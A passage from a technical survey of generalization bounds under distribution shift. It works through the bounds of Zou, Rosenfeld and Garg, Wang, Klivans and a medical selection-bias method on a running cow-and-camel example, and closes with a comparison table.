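With the four combinations of animal and background as cells, $r$ is 0 for both rules and the sum is 0.9, twice the total variation distance. The bounds are therefore 0.90 for the animal rule and 0.95 for the background rule, worse than those of the corrected theorem. With a single cell, the sum is 0. The bound is then 0 for the animal rule and above 2 for the background rule, whose loss varies between 0 and 1. But the developer can't know $r$ for that cell without already knowing that the animal rule is right everywhere.

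Zou and colleagues therefore bound $r$ using the model's sharpness, which measures how steeply the training loss rises around the trained weights. They prove this bound for networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed. In an experiment with rotated digits, flatter solutions did better on new angles. But sharpness depends only on the training data, and a network that relies on a shortcut can also fit those data with a flat solution.

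They also tested the bound on skewed data, using 500 training examples like those in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, where some features follow the label and others follow an attribute. The test data were always balanced. Worst-group error was lowest when the attribute matched the label in half of the training examples, and it rose as the majority's share grew. The bound followed this pattern and was lower than one based on the HΔH-divergence. It also stayed level as the model grew, while the sampling term of the HΔH bound kept rising.

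The bound's values do not guarantee low error. Zou and colleagues used 1,000 cells, and with 500 examples the sampling term in their formula is about 5, even though the loss is between 0 and 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 1.25 million examples. They also compare a bound on the average loss with the error on the worst group, which can be much higher than the average.

### Comparing only with the trained model

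Rosenfeld and Garg compare other hypotheses only with the trained classifier, $\hat h$. Their disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(\hat h,h')=\varepsilon_T(\hat h,h')-\varepsilon_S(\hat h,h').$$

If $h'$ were the true labelling function, this would be exactly the rise in error from source to target. They train a "critic" $h'$ to agree with $\hat h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target, then measure Δ on held-out data. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, the bound is

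$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h)\le\hat\Delta(\hat h,h')+\hat\varepsilon_S(\hat h)+\sqrt{\Bigl(\frac{2}{n_S}+\frac{1}{2n_T}\Bigr)\log\frac1\delta}.$$

With 10,000 examples from each domain and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.027. The corrected theorem's margin for a large network was 149.

Fixing one hypothesis isn't enough if the critic can be any network. In the date-stamp example, a critic could disagree with $\hat h$ on only the stamped photographs, which would make Δ equal to 1. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to linear functions of the trained network's features or logits (the scores it gives each class).

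With this restriction, they have to assume that the true labelling function has a discrepancy no larger than the critic's. They argue that this should usually hold, because the critic is trained to find labels that make $\hat h$ fail and the true labels aren't chosen that way. They point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They use unlabelled data to check it roughly, by computing a score from the course of the critic's training that correlates with how tight the bound is.

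They checked the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. In the table, "coverage" is the percentage of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The first two methods are earlier and estimate the error without bounding it.

| Method | Mean gap between predicted and true error | Coverage | Coverage after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
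| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100 | 100 |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 98.9 | 75.0 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6 | 41.7 |

This is the strongest empirical record of any bound in this section, but it doesn't carry over to the photographs. If $\hat h$ is the animal rule, the critic can be the background rule, which disagrees with it on 5 per cent of the source and 50 per cent of the target, so the bound is 0.45. If $\hat h$ is the background rule, the critic can be the animal rule, and the bound is 0.5. The corrected theorem gives the same values.

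The bound for the animal rule falls to 0 if the network's features contain only the animal, because no critic can use the background. But if the features contain only the background, no critic can use the animal, and the bound for the background rule is 0.05. The assumption fails in this case, and domain-adversarial training makes such failures more likely because it removes features that distinguish the domains. This explains the lower coverage in the last column.

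### Using the spurious feature

Sometimes the developer knows which feature is misleading. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features*, replace the divergence with a count based on this knowledge. Let $c(h)$ be the fraction of training examples that $h$ classifies correctly but would misclassify for some other value of the misleading feature. Then

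$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+c(h)+\phi,$$

where φ is an ordinary sampling term. The formula needs no target data, and λ is 0 because they assume that one rule is right everywhere.

For the animal rule, $c$ is 0. With four hypotheses, 10,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, φ is 0.015, so the bound on the rule's error is 1.5 per cent. For the background rule, $c$ is 0.95 and the bound is 100 per cent, twice the true error.

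Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the running case. Wang and colleagues assume that the misleading rule fits every training input, so there are no minority examples. They also assume that whenever a model is right, it has fully learned one of the two rules for that example, though real networks may mix them.

For the photographs, a direct argument avoids both assumptions. Cows make up half of each set, and only the backgrounds differ between the sets. If $h$ misclassifies a cow on sand, it would also misclassify a training cow moved onto sand. The test error therefore can't exceed the fraction of training animals that $h$ gets wrong on at least one background, which is $\varepsilon_S(h)+c(h)$.

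Wang and colleagues show that, under further conditions, $c(h)$ is at most half the HΔH-divergence plus the fraction of target examples that $h$ gets right only through the misleading feature. They emphasise the case where this fraction is 0, so $c(h)$ is at most half the divergence. On a balanced test, however, the background predicts the correct label for half of the examples. If training contains no minority examples, the background rule has $c=1$, while half the divergence is only 0.5.

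Computing $c(h)$ requires changing the misleading feature in each example, for instance by pasting the animals onto other backgrounds. A developer who can do this convincingly can also build the balanced test set and measure the error on it, so the idea may be more useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on perturbed images with a penalty for relying on the perturbed features. Its accuracy averaged 64.5 per cent over four ImageNet tests, compared with 61.4 per cent for ordinary training and 64.4 per cent for AugMix, an existing augmentation method.

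### Letting the learner refuse

Every bound so far gives a number, even if the number is useless. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner reject the target sample instead. Two conditions must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the sample, its classifier has a target error of at most a constant times λ, plus a small ε. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts. They prove that no such learner can avoid an error proportional to λ.

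They aim for faster tests because all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. One such test compares moments, the averages of products of up to $k$ features, and rejects if the source and target moments differ too much. Its running time grows roughly as the number of features to the power $k$.

In the photograph example, the shift appears only in the product of the two features. If cow and grass are coded as 1, and camel and sand as −1, each feature averages 0 in both sets, so a test with $k=1$ would accept. The product averages 0.9 in training and 0 in the test set, so a test with $k=2$ would reject. The H-divergence of 2006 missed the same shift because it compared the sets using one hypothesis at a time.

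Klivans and colleagues prove their results for training inputs with a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. The running time is polynomial for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. For general linear classifiers, if none fits both domains perfectly, the exponent in the running time grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For convex sets, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of features.

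A skewed training set and a balanced test usually have different input distributions, so the learner may refuse, which spares the developer a false guarantee but leaves them without a valid one. With group labels, the developer could rebalance the training data first. If the input distribution within each group had stayed the same, the inputs would then match, so a rejection would be a warning that some group's distribution had changed. If the groups have identical inputs and differ only in their labels, as in the blood-test example, the learner has to accept, and the guarantee is useful only if λ is small.

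### Partial knowledge of the target population

In medicine, developers often know something about the people missing from their data. A census might give the joint distribution of age and income, but only averages for everything else. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* gives a bound for this situation. Let $U$ be the variables that affect who enters the data and whose joint distribution in the target population is known, and let $U^*$ be the other variables that affect it. If ℓ is the model's loss,

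$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[w(U)\,\varphi\,\ell\bigr].$$

The weight $w(U)$ is the density ratio for the known variables, and the factor φ accounts for the others. For each example, φ is the largest probability of the features and label under any value of $U^*$, divided by their average probability in the training data for people with the same $U$.

If the group is the only variable that matters and its target share is known, φ is 1. The weights are then the ordinary rebalancing weights, and the bound equals the balanced error. If the target share is unknown, and the features and label reveal the group, the bound becomes the sum of the two group errors. If a classifier gets 2 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority wrong, for example, this bound is 12 per cent, but its balanced error is 6 per cent and its error on any mixture of the groups is at most 10 per cent.

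The theorem assumes that the selection variables explain all the difference between the data and the population, which is the earlier assumption that groups stay the same. It also assumes that everyone in the target population has some chance of being in the data. In practice, the method relies on a guess about which variables belong in $U^*$ and on probabilities estimated from finite samples.

The researchers simulated selection among 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. The estimated bound held in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for the best of the other methods, which reweighted by the known variables alone. On average the bound exceeded the true logarithmic loss by 0.06. Small samples and strong selection made failures more likely.

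### What each bound needs

The table shows what each bound requires beyond labelled training data, and the value it gives for each of the two rules. Every bound in the table that gives the animal rule a value of 0 uses target labels, group information or knowledge of the spurious feature.

| Bound | Additional information or assumption | Animal rule (true error 0) | Background rule (true error 0.5) |
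|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected theorem | target inputs, small λ | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Discrepancy, Mansour and colleagues | target inputs, target labels for two terms | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| First bound of Germain and colleagues | target inputs, target labels for the last term | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second bound of Germain and colleagues | target inputs, density ratio (here from the group shares) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Zou and colleagues, four cells | target examples sorted into cells, a limit on how much the loss varies within a cell | 0.90 | 0.95 |
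| Rosenfeld and Garg | target inputs, an assumption about the critic that unlabelled data can check only roughly | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | the spurious feature and a way to change it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Klivans and colleagues | target inputs, a standard training distribution | may refuse | may refuse |
| Selection bias in medical models | group labels and target group shares | 0 | 0.50 |
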